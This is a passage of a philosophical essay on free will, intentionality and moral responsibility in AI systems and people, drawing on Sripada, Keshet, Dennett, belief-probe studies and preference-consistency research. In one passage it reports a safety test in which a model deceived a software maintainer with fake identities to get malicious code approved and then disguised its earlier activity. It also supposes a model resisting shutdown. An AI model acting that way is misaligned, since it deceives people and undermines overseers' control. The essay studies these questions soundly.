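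A robot may be a better example than Ernie, because engineers do design machines to behave as they want. But many people's sense that robots aren't free comes from thinking that robots feel nothing or understand nothing. Hallman's assumption of strong AI is supposed to remove those differences, though readers' intuitions may not adjust to match. If we imagine a robot that understands its situation as well as the accountant does, the claim that it can't be free is much less obvious.

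### Sripada's argument from reward

Sripada reaches a similar conclusion from how reinforcement learners work. He presented the argument in a talk at UMass Amherst's *Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium* in May 2026, but he doesn't seem to have published it as a paper yet, and his slides only outline some of the steps. He wants an argument that doesn't depend on determinism or on Strawson's claim that people must be responsible for their own preferences.

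He describes a simple learner that can get either cheese or grapes. Say that its reward function gives 10 for cheese and 0 for grapes. The learner might take the grapes by accident, or because it hasn't yet found out which path leads to which. But once its value estimates are accurate and it makes no mistakes, it will always go for the cheese. In Sripada's terms, it can't "knowingly and competently" choose grapes. Now imagine an accountant whose reward function gives 10 for her manager's approval and 0 for telling the bank the truth. The argument can then proceed:

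1. A designer or biology sets a reinforcement learner's reward function in advance, and this function establishes what the learner seeks for its own sake.
2. A learner with a bad reward function can't knowingly and competently choose good acts over the bad ones that the function favours.
3. It can't correct the function by learning, because the function is the standard by which it learns.
4. A learner with both of these limits is not morally responsible for its bad acts.
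5. So reinforcement learners are not truly responsible for what they do.

If Sripada is right, AI agents built this way are not truly responsible, and neither are people if they are built this way too. He thinks it is plausible that people are, but still an open empirical question.

The third step rests on a general feature of machine learning. A training program changes a system's parameters to improve its score on an objective function, a formula for success such as next-token prediction in pre-training. A better score is never grounds for changing the formula. *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) made much the same point about reinforcement learners, describing their goals as external to them, but added that more powerful systems may need a different model of learning.

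Sripada considers several ways to give the learner more freedom. A real person faces far more situations than a choice between cheese and grapes, but a bad reward function would still determine what counted as success in all of them. Randomness would make the learner harder to predict without changing its aims.

A designer could instead let the learner acquire its reward function, perhaps by trying several candidates and keeping the best. But the learner would need a standard for comparing them, and Sripada says that this would be a higher-order reward function, which the designer would again have set in advance. If the higher-order function favours whatever pleases managers, the learner will settle on a first-order function that does the same.

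The next proposal is to reward the learner for doing whatever morality requires, and leave it to work out what that is. The learner might begin with the principle that it may deceive others when this serves its interests, ask whether it could rationally will that everyone follow this principle, and then reject it. Sripada replies that a learner whose target is to do whatever its selfish interests require could go through the same reasoning and reach the same moral principle, but the principle would not motivate it.

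The last proposal is an analogy with Bayesian learning, in which a person starts with a degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in. Suppose one auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a firm is hiding losses, and another thinks there is a 90% chance. They then find five independent pieces of evidence, each four times as likely if the firm is hiding losses as if it isn't. Each piece multiplies the odds by 4, so together they multiply them by 1,024. The first auditor's odds rise from 1/9 to about 114, a probability of 99.1%, and the second's rise from 9 to 9,216, a probability of 99.99%. After this much evidence, their starting points hardly matter. Perhaps enough experience would likewise bring learners with different reward functions to the same, correct aims.

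Sripada answers that this compares the wrong things. The auditors' beliefs correspond to a reinforcement learner's value estimates and policy, because these are what learning changes. The reward function corresponds to the standard of accuracy for beliefs, such as the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a degree of belief and 1 if the belief is true or 0 if it is false. The auditors converge because they share such a standard. If one of them had scored her beliefs by how much they reassured her, more evidence would not have corrected her standard. Similarly, experience makes a learner with a bad reward function better at getting what that function rewards.

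These replies have merit, but two of the steps are weak. The second step is close to being true by definition. "Competently" means without errors, and a learner that knows how to get cheese but takes grapes counts as making one. A similar limit applies to anyone who acts on her values. If the accountant cares most about honesty, all things considered, she can't hide the loss without a mistake or a failure of will. Many compatibilists would say this shows how firmly she controls what she does. So the inability does not excuse her by itself. The fact that she neither chose her values nor can revise them might excuse her, and this brings Sripada closer to Strawson than he wants to be.

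The move from the fourth step to the fifth also needs further support. Sripada's intuition concerns a learner with a bad reward function. But on some theories that De Marco and Cyr discuss, responsibility requires, roughly, the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. A learner whose rewards favour honesty has that ability, so on these theories it could deserve praise for refusing, even if a learner with bad rewards didn't deserve blame for complying.

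### The gap between reward and goals

Sripada's first step is also open to question, because a system may pursue something other than its reward. Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward mainly strengthens the computations that led to it. If a robot gets reward for picking up trash, training may build routines for recognising trash, seeking it and putting it away. The robot would then pursue trash, and would not have to care about the reward signal or judge outcomes by reward.

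In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the program often ran past it to the end of the level. It still handled the obstacles skilfully, so it hadn't lost its ability to play. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the program had learned a goal that matched the reward in training but not in new situations.

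Sripada could say that the program's value estimates were wrong, so it wasn't acting knowingly. This is reasonable during training, when further rewards could correct the estimates. But it seems odd to say that a deployed language model is ignorant of rewards it will never get. Once training ends, the reward function is part of the model's history, and the model's values, if it has any, depend on its parameters.

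One could still object that training set those parameters and that the model can't revise them. But the same would be true if developers had somehow written the values in by hand, so the objection is about where the values came from rather than about reinforcement learning in particular.

The gap might be smaller in a system that never stops learning. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* discusses a possible future AI that learns roughly as brains do, so that its motivations match its reward function more and more closely. The worry is that the match could become too close. If human approval is part of the reward, the system might kidnap people and force them to approve. Sripada's first step would describe such a system fairly well.

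It is uncertain whether this describes people. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) list several dogmas that have shaped the field, including the idea that all goals amount to maximising a reward signal. At the same UMass Amherst symposium, Paul de Font-Reaulx proposed that biological reward signals are evidence about a more basic kind of value, much as sight gives us evidence about the things around us. On his view, a person could perhaps discount a reward as misleading, as she discounts the bent look of a stick in water. Sripada could reply that her mind still aims at this basic value and that she didn't choose this aim.

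People seem to revise their ends. A man who has lived for his career has a child and, within a month, puts the child first. Sripada would say that the basis for his attachments, such as a disposition to enjoy closeness and care, was there all along and now has a new object. That is believable for a new parent, but harder to believe of someone who stops eating meat because of an argument, against her tastes, habits and family's wishes. Sripada could say that an earlier attachment to fairness or compassion made the argument persuasive. To test this, researchers would have to identify the basis beforehand and predict which arguments would persuade which people.

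People's innate rewards are also mixed. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* mentions relief from pain, food when hungry and various social drives. Even a selfish person usually has some concern for others, which an argument or a friend can appeal to. It is easiest to agree with Sripada that nobody is to blame when a learner's rewards are all bad, but few people are like that. He could answer that having mixed rewards is itself a matter of luck, but so is having any capacity, including the capacity to reason.

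### Accepting that Plum may be responsible

McKenna thinks compatibilists should respond to the Plum case by questioning the first premise. They could instead look for a difference between Plum and an ordinary person, but he expects this only to postpone the problem, because an incompatibilist can usually change the story to remove the difference.

McKenna therefore goes through Pereboom's cases in reverse. In Case 4 Plum is an ordinary man. He can feel guilt about killing Ms White, resents people who wrong him, and developed morally in the usual way. Someone who has not made up her mind about determinism should allow that he might be responsible. Pereboom says that nothing relevant changes between one case and the next, so she should allow the same in Cases 3, 2 and 1. McKenna concludes only that it isn't clear that Plum lacks responsibility in Case 1.

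Fischer's *The Zygote Argument remixed* treats Ernie in a similar way. In his story, John and Mary conceive Ernie despite using contraception. Whether they had intended to have a baby surely makes no difference to Ernie's responsibility thirty years later. Fischer then gives them more and more detailed intentions, until they conceive Ernie precisely so that he will perform his act. If none of this affects Ernie's responsibility, Fischer asks, why should it matter when Diana has the intentions instead?

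Fischer calls the result a stalemate. People who begin with Diana tend to conclude that nobody is responsible in a deterministic world, and people who begin with John and Mary tend to conclude that Ernie is responsible. He admits that his own story gives no positive support to compatibilism. A critic could reverse Hallman's argument in the same way. If ordinary people are free and the robot doesn't differ from them in any relevant way, the robot is free too.

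But the intuition that the scientists' victim is not responsible is strong, and McKenna agrees that it deserves some weight. Compatibilists have tried to explain it while still holding him responsible. According to De Marco and Cyr, Fischer has argued elsewhere that people are responding to the victim's lack of autonomy, which Fischer thinks responsibility doesn't require. McKenna has suggested that someone whose values change through manipulation can be responsible for what she does afterwards but not for the character she acts from. If the same held for a trained model, the refusal could be its own doing even though its honesty was not.

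### Bypassing capacities or forming them

Other compatibilists think history matters. Mele contrasts two killers. Chuck enjoyed torturing animals when he was young but had misgivings about it, so he freely worked on himself until they went away. Sally was exceptionally kind until last night, when psychologists replaced her values with Chuck's while she slept. Today each of them has killed someone, acting on much the same values. Most people would blame Chuck, but many would not blame Sally.

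Nothing in Sally's present state reveals the problem. She is surprised to want to kill her neighbour, but when she reflects on the desire, she finds that it fits her values perfectly. Strawson observes that a desire can seem alien to someone only in contrast with other traits that don't, and the psychologists left Sally with no traits that contrast with this desire.

Mele argues that Sally isn't responsible because the change bypassed her capacities for control over her own mental life. Chuck used those capacities to become what he is, but Sally never had the chance. Fischer and Ravizza also try to make a person's history count, by requiring that she take responsibility for the mechanism she acts on. A rival explanation is that Sally isn't responsible because other people did this to her. To test it, philosophers imagine that a freak electromagnetic storm has the same effect on a woman called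 Natalie. If Natalie isn't responsible either, the manipulators can't be the whole explanation. De Marco's *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing* defends the bypassing view against an argument that cases like Natalie's support the rival.

The bypassing view can't excuse Ernie, however, because Diana finished her work before he had any capacities to bypass. Huoranszki accepts something like this result in *Physical Determinism, Zygote-Manipulation and Responsible Agency*, arguing that lacking control over one's own zygote undermines responsibility only in exceptional conditions.

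Whether training a language model is more like making Ernie or altering Sally depends on the stage of training. At the start of pre-training, the network has no capacity to weigh reasons, so training can't bypass one. If training gives the model that capacity, it forms the model roughly as early childhood forms a person. Later training is harder to classify, because the model may by then have some ability to assess reasons, and the training program changes its parameters without regard to its assessment. The closest parallel to Sally's case would be if a company took a finished model with a settled tendency to report losses and retrained it overnight on dishonest reports.

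Later training does not necessarily bypass the model's capacities just because it changes the parameters directly. Learning also changes the connections in the accountant's brain directly, and she never approves the changes one by one. The important question seems to be whether her judgement had any influence on the result. She could have disagreed when a supervisor explained why a hidden loss harms the bank. In Constitutional AI, the model criticises its own drafts and developers train it on the revisions, so its judgements have some influence on what it becomes. When a training program only adjusts the model towards answers that people preferred, its judgements may have much less influence.

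Developers could investigate this in a way that no one can with people. They could keep a copy of the model from before a round of training, explain the training's purpose to it, show it examples of the changes to expect, and ask for objections. If the copy accepted good changes and gave reasons against bad ones, and the developers revised their plans in response, the new values would depend partly on the old model's judgement. Sally's psychologists never consulted her, and she would have been horrified. But the copy's answers would depend on its own earlier training, so a follower of Strawson would not be persuaded.

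In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing the character it wants its Claude models to have, which it uses in training. Anthropic compares Claude's character, which came from its nature and training, with human character, which comes from people's nature and experience. It hopes that Claude can regard its values as its own and not as outside constraints. It also hopes that Claude can have a compatibilist kind of freedom, in which its actions and attitudes are a coherent, rational expression of what it is and one that it endorses.

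This statement describes what a developer hopes to achieve, and it isn't evidence that any model's values are its own. Anthropic says it doesn't treat Claude's endorsement of the constitution as strong evidence that the document is right, because training on the document shaped that endorsement. If Anthropic had trained Claude on a different constitution, Claude would probably endorse that one. The same doubt applies to the accountant's approval of how her parents raised her, though she has also spent thirty years dealing with people who grew up differently and could tell her that her parents were wrong.

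## The view that machines have no aims of their own

Asking whether training can make a model's values its own assumes that the model has values. Some philosophers and computer scientists deny that it does. In their view, the accountant refused the manager's request, while the model only produced the text of a refusal. Some say this is because nothing means anything to the model, others because it doesn't keep itself going as living things do, and others because it feels nothing.

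Would each of these reasons exclude every possible machine, or only those that companies build now? Would it also exclude people, whose basic aims came from evolution?

### Intrinsic and derived intentionality

The philosopher John Searle distinguished two ways of being about something, which he called intrinsic and derived intentionality. When the accountant thinks that the bank will rely on her figures, her thought is intrinsically about the bank, whether or not anyone interprets it. Her figures have derived intentionality, since they are about the loss only because people read them that way.

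Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, illustrates the difference with a thermometer that shows 22°C. The reading is about the temperature only for the people who use the thermometer. A person who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't has made a mistake, whereas a thermometer that gives a wrong reading is only faulty.

In his best-known argument about computers, from 1980, Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book that tells him which Chinese characters to send out in response to those that come in. With a good enough book, his answers would satisfy a Chinese speaker outside, but he would understand none of them. A computer also handles symbols by following rules, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Critics answered that the man is only one part of the system, and the whole system might understand.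 Searle replied that the man could memorise the book and would still know no Chinese.

### Keshet's argument

Keshet, an engineer, applies the distinction to language models. His argument, slightly condensed, is:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments.
2. Such an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and the ability to take its actions as its own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
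4. Language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to take actions as their own, so they lack this free will.
5. So language models are not morally responsible for anything.

Keshet supports the first premise by comparing someone who deliberately deceives another person with someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. We blame only the deceiver, whose act expresses a commitment, though a bad one. For the second premise, he considers a person who intends to keep a promise. She can later tell whether she kept it, and she can stand by it or disown it. To do this, she must understand the promise herself, and it isn't enough that observers can interpret her behaviour as promising. The third premise is compatible with determinism, because Keshet takes free will to be acting for reasons and regarding one's acts as one's own.

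The fourth premise is the controversial one. Keshet argues that training on text teaches a model which words go together but gives it no access to what the words refer to. He relies on what the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the symbol grounding problem. If a system's symbols are defined only by other symbols, it is hard to see how they could mean anything to the system, just as nobody could learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone. Keshet thinks this problem also applies to models that take in images or sound, because studies suggest that they still rely mostly on text. He adds that a model may write several lines of reasoning and pick the most common conclusion without recognising any of them as a reason, and that random sampling introduces chance but doesn't make the model the author of its choices.

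His account of training is incomplete because it covers only pre-training on human text. In reinforcement learning, models also learn from answers they generate themselves.

Keshet also claims that a model's computation involves no self-reference. Fenoglio's *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) reviews experiments that suggest this claim is too strong. Some models can partly recognise text they wrote earlier. Models trained to have a certain habit could describe it when asked. In one study, Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into a model's activity. The model's reports about its own state sometimes reflected the concept, though very unreliably. These results show that a model can have some information about itself, which falls short of taking an action as its own.

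Fenoglio doesn't think such abilities could ever amount to a commitment. In his view, a commitment is a standing among other people, who can challenge what someone says, penalise her, or stop trusting her. So no test of a model's behaviour could show that it has this standing, though he leaves open whether future institutions could give it to an artificial system. This account fits promises better than private resolutions. A castaway who resolves to ration his food seems committed to doing so, although nobody is there to hold him to it.

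### Dennett's reply

Daniel Dennett rejected the distinction the argument depends on. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he imagined someone who has herself frozen so that she can see the twenty-fifth century. She builds a robot to protect her capsule for the four hundred years, and it can find energy, avoid danger, and make new plans when circumstances change. By Searle's standard, all the robot's aims derive from hers. But natural selection built people in much the same way, as machines for preserving genes. Dennett argued that if the robot's aims are merely derived, ours are too, and derived aims must be real enough to count as aims.

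A follower of Searle can fairly object that the sleeper has thoughts and genes don't, so people can't have borrowed their intentionality from their genes. But if a robot's aims are derived only because an engineer intended them, an identical robot assembled by a freak accident would have no derived aims, and might have intrinsic ones. It is hard to believe that two identical robots could differ in this way.

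Dennett also observed that a person consists of about a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless little robot, with no extra ingredient. List uses this to argue that a description of a system's small parts can't rule out agency in the whole. Neither a description of the accountant's neurons nor one of a model's token probabilities would mention the bank.

Keshet answers objections of this kind in an appendix. He replies to Dennett that treating a system as if it had beliefs may help us predict it but doesn't make the beliefs meaningful to the system. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks successful prediction settles the question, but it is less effective against List, who treats such success only as evidence of real beliefs.

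Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of what causes it and what it causes, whatever the system is made of. Keshet replies that a model could give the same outputs as a person for the same inputs without its states meaning anything to it. But functionalists also care about the states between input and output, so answering them requires looking inside the model.

### Beliefs in language models

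In *Still no lie detector for language models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2025) consider the claim that a model can't have beliefs because it only predicts tokens. Murray Shanahan, for example, wrote in 2022 that a basic language model contains knowledge only in the sense that an encyclopedia does. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that what a system is trained to do doesn't determine how it does it. Someone who has to get from Prague to Toronto will do better with accurate beliefs about flights, and a model may likewise predict text better if it keeps track of what is true.

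They compare this to predicting the tosses of a coin that may be biased. The observer sees only heads and tails, but she will predict better if she estimates the bias, which she never sees. Similarly, a model continuing an auditor's letter might do better if some internal state tracked whether the company had hidden a loss.

There is evidence that learning to predict symbols can give a system an internal representation of what the symbols describe, at least when that is as simple as a game board. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and its behaviour changed when the researchers altered this representation.

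Finding information inside a model isn't enough to show that the model has a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann take three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding: the internal pattern must carry information about something, the system must use the pattern in its task, and the pattern must be able to be wrong. To show why use matters, they imagine an investor whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. She can make excellent forecasts by reversing whatever he says, but her forecasts aren't his beliefs, because he relies on his own forecasts when he buys shares.

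They then tested ways of reading beliefs from a model with a probe, a small program that takes the model's internal activity as input. In a method from Burns and colleagues, the probe receives the activity for a statement and for its negation, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". It gives each a number between 0 and 1, which we can call p and q. Training adjusts the probe to make this sum small:

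(1 − p − q)² + (min{p, q})²

The first term penalises the probe if the two numbers don't add up to 1. The second penalises uncertain answers. If p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, the total is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. But the formula doesn't depend on which statement is true. A probe that gave 1 to every statement without a "not" and 0 to every statement with one would score a perfect 0 without distinguishing true statements from false ones.

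Burns and colleagues reported that their method was more than 80% accurate on many datasets. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried it on a model called LLaMA 30b, accuracy was between 50% and 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score. Most of the probes had learned to detect negation. Even an accurate probe might have found something other than truth, such as whether a statement is both true and commonly believed. These failures show that beliefs are hard to measure, but not that models lack them. Levinstein and Herrmann think that whether models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

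Later studies are more encouraging. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out conditions that a belief-like state should meet, and *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) reports tests of four of them:

- Accuracy: large models' internal states distinguished true statements from false ones well.
- Use: when the researchers pushed those states in one direction or the other, the models' later behaviour reliably changed.
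- Coherence: the states fitted together only moderately well, for example across different sets of statements.
- Uniformity: probes trained on varied data found much the same pattern across different subjects.

Smolin (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, studied outputs instead. He asked whether an observer could infer a single degree of belief from some of a model's answers and use it to predict the model's responses to new prompts. For example, if a model's answers suggest that it is 90% sure the bank will see the report, that figure should help predict which bets it would accept and what it would advise the manager to do. Smolin found that this works well for highly capable models, and that it generally works better the more capable the model is.

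These results make it hard to say that a model contains nothing like a belief. Keshet could still deny that the states mean anything to the model, but he would have to say what else the model lacks. He allows that intrinsic intentionality may be a physical process but doesn't say what evidence would show that a system has it.

His remaining two replies also make claims that researchers could test. He tells compatibilists that a model's behaviour follows statistical correlations, not reasons. But a network might respond to reasons by tracking correlations, and changing the reasons in a request would help show whether it does. He also says that a model may write that people ought to keep promises and elsewhere justify breaking one, with no capacity to reconcile the two. People contradict themselves about promises too, so the contradiction matters less than whether a model can notice and correct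 it.

### Meaningful words

Another reply concerns the model's words. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, begins with an ant that happens to trace the sentence "Nero played while Rome burned" on a beach. The ant hasn't said anything, but Grindrod argues that a language model's sentences differ from the ant's, even if the model has no beliefs or intentions.

He relies on Ruth Millikan's theory, in which words have functions much as hearts do. People keep reproducing a word because using it benefits both speakers and hearers. A statement's function is to give hearers a true belief, and it does this by corresponding to a state of the world, as a bee's dance corresponds to the position of nectar. A particular use of a sentence gets its meaning from this history, not from a thought behind it.

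The ant's sentence has no such history, because its shape is a coincidence. But a language model produces a word because of how people have used it. If training has made the model sensitive to the purposes the word serves, those purposes help explain why the model produces it. Grindrod contrasts this with a program that chooses each word based only on which word most often follows the previous one. Such a program probably captures too little of why people use the words it produces.

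He also uses Gareth Evans's distinction between people who add to what a community knows about a named thing and people who only rely on that knowledge. The accountant can do both for the bank because she has met its staff. She can only rely on what others have passed down about Aristotle, but she still talks about him when she uses his name, and a model is in the same position with every name.

So the model's sentence about the bank may well mean what it seems to mean. But Freire and colleagues point out that this wouldn't justify attributing a mind to the model. An automatic announcement that a train is late is meaningful and can be true, although the loudspeaker believes nothing. Grindrod agrees that whether a model's sentences have meaning is a separate question from whether the model has a mind, and he doubts that language models have mental intentionality.

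His doubt comes from a related theory of what thoughts are about. When a frog flicks its tongue at a speck of dirt, we can say that it mistook the dirt for a fly, because evolution selected its eyes and brain for catching flies. Pre-training selects a model for predicting words. A model could learn to predict an invented language just as well, even if its words referred to nothing, so the skill need not involve the world.

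Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière suggest that later training may supply the missing connection. If people reward true answers, the model may acquire the function of matching its answers to the world. Grindrod finds it odd that a comparatively minor stage of training could determine whether a model has intentionality. This isn't a strong objection, since one stroke of a magnet can turn a needle into a compass needle. A bigger problem is that people reward what they *think* is true, so the model may instead acquire the function of satisfying them. Rewarding results that a computer can check makes this less likely.

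None of these arguments about meaning rules out every machine. Keshet limits his to systems that learn by predicting tokens and produce their output by sampling. Searle's covers anything said to think merely because it runs the right program, but he allowed that a machine with the same causal powers as a brain could think. The frog theory doesn't rule out people, because it traces meaning to evolution. Keshet's argument might rule them out if it rests on describing a model's parts as mechanical, since people's parts can be described that way too. If he means that nothing is present to the model in the way things are present to us, his claim is about consciousness.

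### Staying alive

Other philosophers think that a system's aims come from its need to keep itself in existence. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, give three conditions for being an agent:

- Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings by its own activity, so its boundary doesn't depend on where an observer chooses to draw it.
- Normativity: things can go well or badly for the system by a standard that comes from what it needs to continue existing.
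- Interactional asymmetry: the system actively regulates its exchanges with the world, and isn't just pushed around.

A bacterium meets all three conditions. It builds and repairs its own membrane, sugar is good for it because it would die without food, and it swims to where there is more sugar.

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, conclude that language models are not agents in this sense, and compare them to a library that talks. A model isn't the product of its own activity. Developers produce its parameters, and answering the manager doesn't change them. It doesn't generate its own norms either. Agreeing to hide the loss would bring it no closer to ceasing to exist. Barandiaran and Almendros think it fails the third condition only in part, because it produces the replies but doesn't start the exchange or keep it going.

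The point about starting exchanges is the easiest to dispute. List grants that many AI systems wait for a prompt, but compares them to hibernating animals, whose agency is only dormant. A drone that guards a coastline for months, responding to threats nobody had defined in advance, would take plenty of initiative.

Models with tools already do a lot between prompts. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 pursued a goal set by the test. It researched the people who maintained some software, created several fake identities, and tried to trick a maintainer into approving malicious code. When someone challenged it, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Although the model was certainly active, on the biological view it still had no aims of its own, because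 its continued existence did not depend on whether the code was approved.

A model might also try to prevent its own shutdown so that it could finish a task. This wouldn't clearly satisfy the second condition, because the model would be seeking survival for the sake of the task, whereas a bacterium's tasks matter to it because it has to survive.

People don't always fit that pattern. A hunger striker refuses food, knowing that she may die, because she cares more about her cause. A parent runs into a burning house to save a child. These are clear cases of agency, but neither person judges what they do by whether it helps them survive, a standard that would make the hunger striker's refusal a malfunction.

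Evolution doesn't consistently favour the survival of the individual either. A worker honeybee that stings a bear to defend the hive usually dies. Evolution gave many animals aims that serve their offspring or relatives, and pursuing those aims sometimes kills them. If an aim belongs to an agent only when it serves that agent's survival, some of the aims people care about most aren't their own.

One defence is that survival makes a system an agent but doesn't determine all its later aims. The hunger striker's body still maintains itself, and her protest has force partly because food matters to her. But if an agent can adopt aims that conflict with survival, it is unclear why it must start with survival.

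A more ambitious defence is that organisms maintain more than their bodies. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, traces agency from self-maintaining protocells, which are simpler than any bacterium, up to human autonomy. By extension, a person's habits and commitments could also form a self-sustaining pattern. The hunger striker would then be preserving who she is while harming her body.

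This accounts for the hunger striker, but it makes the conditions easier for a machine to meet. A model could keep notes of its commitments, consult them before it acts, and repair them if someone tampered with them. If a self-sustaining pattern of commitments is enough to set norms for a person, a defender must explain why it wouldn't be enough for a machine. The defender can insist that the pattern must grow out of a living body, but then the machine is excluded because it lacks such a body. Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, finds a "problematic ambiguity" in how this school of thought defines value and norms, and the case of the hunger striker shows why that ambiguity matters.

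The three conditions exclude only certain machines, and Barandiaran and colleagues don't restrict agency to living organisms. Dennett's robot already has to find energy and avoid danger, so it would come close to meeting the conditions if it also built and repaired its own body. Under these conditions, a bacterium would count as an agent but a program that plans a brilliant game of chess would not. That makes sense if the subject is how agency began in nature, but it is less helpful for deciding whether a model that refuses to hide a loss has acted on a preference.

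### Feeling

Some philosophers hold that a language model lacks experience. In *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* (2009), Kenneth Einar Himma starts from the usual conditions for moral agency, which include being able to choose freely and understanding right and wrong. He argues that each condition presupposes consciousness, so a machine could be a moral agent only if it could be conscious. The way blame works seems to support him, because a reprimand would upset the accountant, but it is hard to see what it could do to something that can't mind being reprimanded.

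Carissa Véliz argues in *Moral zombies* (2021) that algorithms are like the zombies in philosophical thought experiments, which behave exactly like people but experience nothing. She says one must have felt pain to understand what it means to hurt someone. An algorithm's values could be no more than items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights. She concludes that something that feels nothing can't value anything, and so can't act for moral reasons.

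List separates agency from experience, and gives the zombie as an example of something that could have free will without experiencing anything. He allows that people and other animals may always have both. But he says this would be a fact about how they evolved, unless someone could show that having beliefs and goals itself requires experience.

Some philosophers believe that machines have no aims of their own. List knows this, and he prefers definitions with as few assumptions as possible. That is a sensible way to keep two questions apart, but it can't show that Véliz is wrong. List also disagrees with Himma and Véliz less than it seems, because they are mainly concerned with moral agency, and he agrees that this requires more than making choices.

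The two views do conflict over whether something without feelings can value anything. If a value is a standing preference that guides choices, it can. Véliz could reply that we mean something else when we say the accountant values honesty. But she describes an algorithm's values as items with weights, and Sripada describes the accountant's brain similarly, as comparing options on a single scale. So the weights can't be what makes the difference. If Véliz is right, the difference is that the accountant feels something when she thinks of the bank losing its money.

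List also points to corporations, which economists treat as agents with goals and choices of their own. Fourie reports Manuel Velasquez's objection that beliefs and intentions literally exist only in a conscious mind, so a corporation has them only in an "as-if" sense. Even if List is right about corporations, conscious people do all of a corporation's work, so the example can't show that an agent could exist with no consciousness anywhere in it.

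Unlike the argument from survival, this view has no trouble with people's evolved aims, since evolution also made people conscious. Véliz's claim about pain is harder to apply to everyone, because a few people are born unable to feel physical pain but can still understand why hurting others is bad. They know fear, grief and disappointment, so Véliz could require some experience of suffering rather than physical pain in particular. People also do many things without attending to them, as when the accountant turns down a familiar request out of habit. A defender of the view should therefore require only that an agent be capable of experience, not that experience guide every act.

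Whether the view excludes all machines depends on what consciousness is. According to Freire and colleagues, functionalists think the right organisation is enough for consciousness in any material, while Searle regarded consciousness as a biological process that a program can't reproduce just by having the right structure. They cite a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 1% chance that AI systems with subjective experience already existed in 2024, a 25% chance that they would exist by 2034, and a 70% chance by 2100.

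They also report David Chalmers's view that current language models lack several things that consciousness may require, including unified agency. If consciousness requires unified agency and agency requires consciousness, nobody can establish that a machine has one before establishing that it has the other.

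## Whether AI systems have stable values

Even if something without feelings can have values, its preferences have to be stable. Suppose the model refuses to hide the loss when the manager asks "Should you refuse or comply?" but agrees when the manager asks "Should you comply or refuse?" Its choice would then depend on word order, so the refusal would not express any preference about honesty.

A stable preference can still respond to reasons. An accountant who would normally disclose a loss to a bank may agree to leave it out if the bank already knows about it, without having changed her values. Stability means that a choice stays the same when only irrelevant things change, such as the wording of the question or the order of the options. Researchers who test models for this usually treat a preference as only a disposition to choose one thing over another, which lets them set aside whether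 the model feels anything.

### Measuring preferences

The usual method is forced choice. Researchers describe two outcomes, label them A and B, and tell the model to answer with one letter. They ask many times, swap the order of the options, and record how often the model chooses each outcome. Then they look for a set of numbers, called utilities, that would reproduce the choices.

In the best-known study of this kind, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, assumed that the utility of an outcome varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ². The probability that the model picks x over y is then

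P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns any number into a probability. If reporting the loss has an average utility of 1, hiding it has 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose reporting with probability Φ(1), or 0.84. To check the fit, researchers hold some choices back and see whether the utilities predict them.

No set of utilities fits choices that go round in a circle. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked models which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B picked a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. If we assign a utility to sacrificing each person, the athlete's must be higher than the executive's, and the executive's higher than the old woman's.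 The old woman's must then be lower than the athlete's, but the third choice requires it to be higher.

An occasional circle, in which a model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, is weak evidence of unstable values, because a model that answers the three questions at random will produce a circle a quarter of the time. Chawla and colleagues used a test that allows for noise. If a model has a single scale, with the same kind of random noise on every option, and picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. All seven models they tested broke this rule more often than chance would explain, even when the wording and order of the question stayed fixed.

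One explanation is that a model has several orderings, each of them consistent, and follows a different one on different occasions. Suppose it follows each of these three a third of the time:

| Ordering, best first | A or B? | B or C? | A or C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Overall | A wins 2/3 | B wins 2/3 | C wins 2/3 |

The totals form a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A, although none of the orderings does. Voting theorists have long known that a group of voters can produce the same result even when each voter's preferences are consistent.

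### Consistent answers

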